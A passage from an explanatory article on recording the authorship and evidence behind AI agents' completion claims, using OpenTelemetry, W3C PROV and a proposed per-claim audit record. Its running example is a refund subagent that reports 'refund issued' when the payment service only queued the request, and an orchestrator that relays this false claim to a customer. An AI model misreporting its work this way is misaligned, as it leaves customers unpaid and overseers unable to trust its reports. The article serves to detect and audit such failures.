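Where a standard has gaps, developers invent their own fields. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the AI software in the web publishing system Drupal, describes tags that link an agent's requests. Each monitoring tool has to interpret these tags separately, and the developers had already added one that no existing tool read. The proposal would instead use OpenTelemetry's standard conversation identifier, which would group an orchestrator's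 calls with its subagents' calls. Because they would share the identifier, it could not show which of them made a claim.

The other standard, PROV, is better suited to recording authorship. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published it in 2013 to describe where data comes from. It distinguishes between entities (such as a report), activities (such as writing it) and agents (people, organisations or programs with some responsibility for what happened). The relation "was attributed to" connects an entity to an agent, and "acted on behalf of" connects an agent to the agent it represents.

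*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to AI agents. Flowcept is software that stores such records, and its *Data Schemas* documentation lists both AI agents and human users as possible agents, and prompts and responses as data. A company like Meta could therefore record a human caller in the same way as an AI model.

With PROV's relations, a vendor could describe the refund like this:

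1. The report "refund issued" was attributed to the subagent.
2. The subagent acted on behalf of the orchestrator.
3. The message to the customer was attributed to the orchestrator.
4. The activity of writing that message was informed by the activity of writing the report.

An auditor could follow these statements from the message to the subagent's report without asking a model to interpret the trace. But the vendor chooses how much detail to record, and could attribute both texts to "support agent". That would be valid in PROV but no more informative than the label "agent" in A2A. PROV's relations also don't establish that either text is true.

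### A completion record for the refund

A vendor could combine these ideas in one record for each completion claim. The following design takes the links between claims and evidence from LEDGER, the exact wording and evidence hashes from the joint record, the component versions from OpenTelemetry and the statements of authorship from PROV. It is only an illustration, which no standard defines and nobody has tested.

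The table shows the records for the subagent's report and the orchestrator's message to the customer.

| Field | Subagent's report | Orchestrator's message |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "refund issued" | The shop has refunded the $240 |
| Scope | $240, old payment reference, claimed state "paid" | $240, coffee machine order, claimed state "paid" |
| Author and version | Refund subagent, with the versions of its model and instructions | Orchestrator, with the versions of its model and instructions |
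| On behalf of | Orchestrator | The vendor, acting for the shop |
| Observed or relayed | Observed in its own call to the payment service | Relayed from the subagent |
| Evidence | Number of the tool call and hash of "accepted, queued" | Number of the subagent's report, which leads to the same call |
| Check that afternoon | A program compared "paid" with "queued" and found no support | The same program followed the link and found no support |
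| State next morning | Rejected because the reference did not match | Rejected, customer not paid |

The scope has to be precise enough for a program to check. For refunds, the vendor could require the subagent to report one of four states: "requested", "queued", "paid" or "rejected". A program would then compare that state with the status in the payment service's reply. This avoids the problem with word overlap, because the program compares status values instead of sentences. For a file review, the scope could be the list of files the agent says it read, and the evidence could be the tool calls that opened them.

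The subagent might select "queued" but still write "refund issued". The vendor could prevent this by having ordinary software write the sentence about payment status from the selected state. The orchestrator's message could then read "The payment service has accepted your refund request, and it is in the queue." The model could still write the rest of the message.

The runtime should fill in the fields for which component produced a message, which versions were in use and which calls that component made, because it already has this information. It can mark a claim as observed if the cited call is in the component's own trace, and as relayed if the component had only another component's report. Models would do this less reliably, since they sometimes omitted the labels that Basu's system required.

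An auditor uses the labels "observed" and "relayed" mainly to decide which trace to open next. "Observed" describes where the evidence came from, so it must not count as confirmation. The subagent did observe the payment service's reply, but misreported it. "Relayed" does not indicate a fault, since an orchestrator can accurately pass on a report that someone has checked.

Each record also needs a field for later checks. If the runtime queries the payment service for the refund's status at eight the next morning, it should add the response, its source and the time as a new entry and leave the afternoon's entries unchanged. An auditor can then see that the subagent's claim already lacked support when it was made, and that the rejection came later. If nobody has checked yet, the field should be marked "not checked", because an auditor could take an empty field to mean there was no problem.

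In the refund example, if the runtime held back unsupported claims, the afternoon check would have prevented the false message but not the failed refund. The scope fields offer a clue to the cause, since one contains the old reference and the other contains the coffee machine order. A program that compared both fields with the order system would find the mismatch.

When another company runs the subagent, the shop's vendor can record only that the remote agent reported "refund issued" and that its own orchestrator relayed the report. The remote company would have to identify the component and its version and supply the evidence, but the A2A protocol doesn't require it to. The vendor should mark those fields as unavailable and treat the claim as unsupported until it has checked the payment service directly.

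### Storage, privacy and the cost of checking

Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a record took up 1,876 bytes and the trace of an average run 11,243 bytes. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month and two claims in each would need about 38 megabytes a month for the records and 112 megabytes for the traces. Even if real customer conversations were several times longer, they would still need little storage.

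The cost of checking depends far more on the method.

| Check | Cost in the experiments | Cost for 20,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the hashes | 0.47 milliseconds | About 9 seconds |
| Apply the word and conflict rules | 0.23 milliseconds | About 5 seconds |
| Ask an LLM judge | 0.73 seconds and 294 tokens | About 4 hours and 5.9 million tokens |
| Run the task again | 16.9 seconds | About 47 hours for 10,000 conversations |

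(The first figure is for one run of an agent, so the 9 seconds assume the same cost for each claim. Tokens are the pieces of text by which model providers usually charge.)

Running the task again is a poor choice for refunds because it could pay the customer twice. Asking the payment service for a status takes one more call per refund and gives better evidence than any of the four methods in the table.

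Wrong rejections could hurt the shop more than the computing bill. The conflict rules rejected 28 of the 192 supported claims, or about one in seven. If the shop held back a similar share of accurate messages until an employee had read them, customers would wait longer and the shop would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. Fixed states should cause fewer wrong rejections for refunds, but a shop can't reduce every customer question to a short list of states.

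Privacy is harder to deal with. OpenTelemetry makes recording model inputs optional, and warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information. But an auditor needs some of this text to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. A trace with only component names and times could show that the subagent called the payment service, but not that the service answered "queued".

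Hu and colleagues recommend storing only the passages an audit needs, restricting access to raw traces and setting retention limits. For the refund, the vendor could keep the amount, payment reference, status and exact sentence about payment, and delete the rest of the conversation sooner. If a human contractor did the work, a staff number would identify the author without revealing a name to every reader of the record.

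Replacing text with hashes only partly protects it. Anyone who suspects that a reply was "accepted, queued" can hash those words and compare the result with the recorded hash. Hashes of the same text also match across records, so they can reveal that two records concern the same document or customer.

A shop can limit both costs by matching the detail it records to the type of claim. An answer about opening hours may need only the author, the version and the page the agent used. Refunds, cancellations and deletions justify a full record and a later check of the environment state, because a false report can leave a customer without money or data. The vendor should choose these categories in advance, since an agent that mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one is unlikely to request an extra check.
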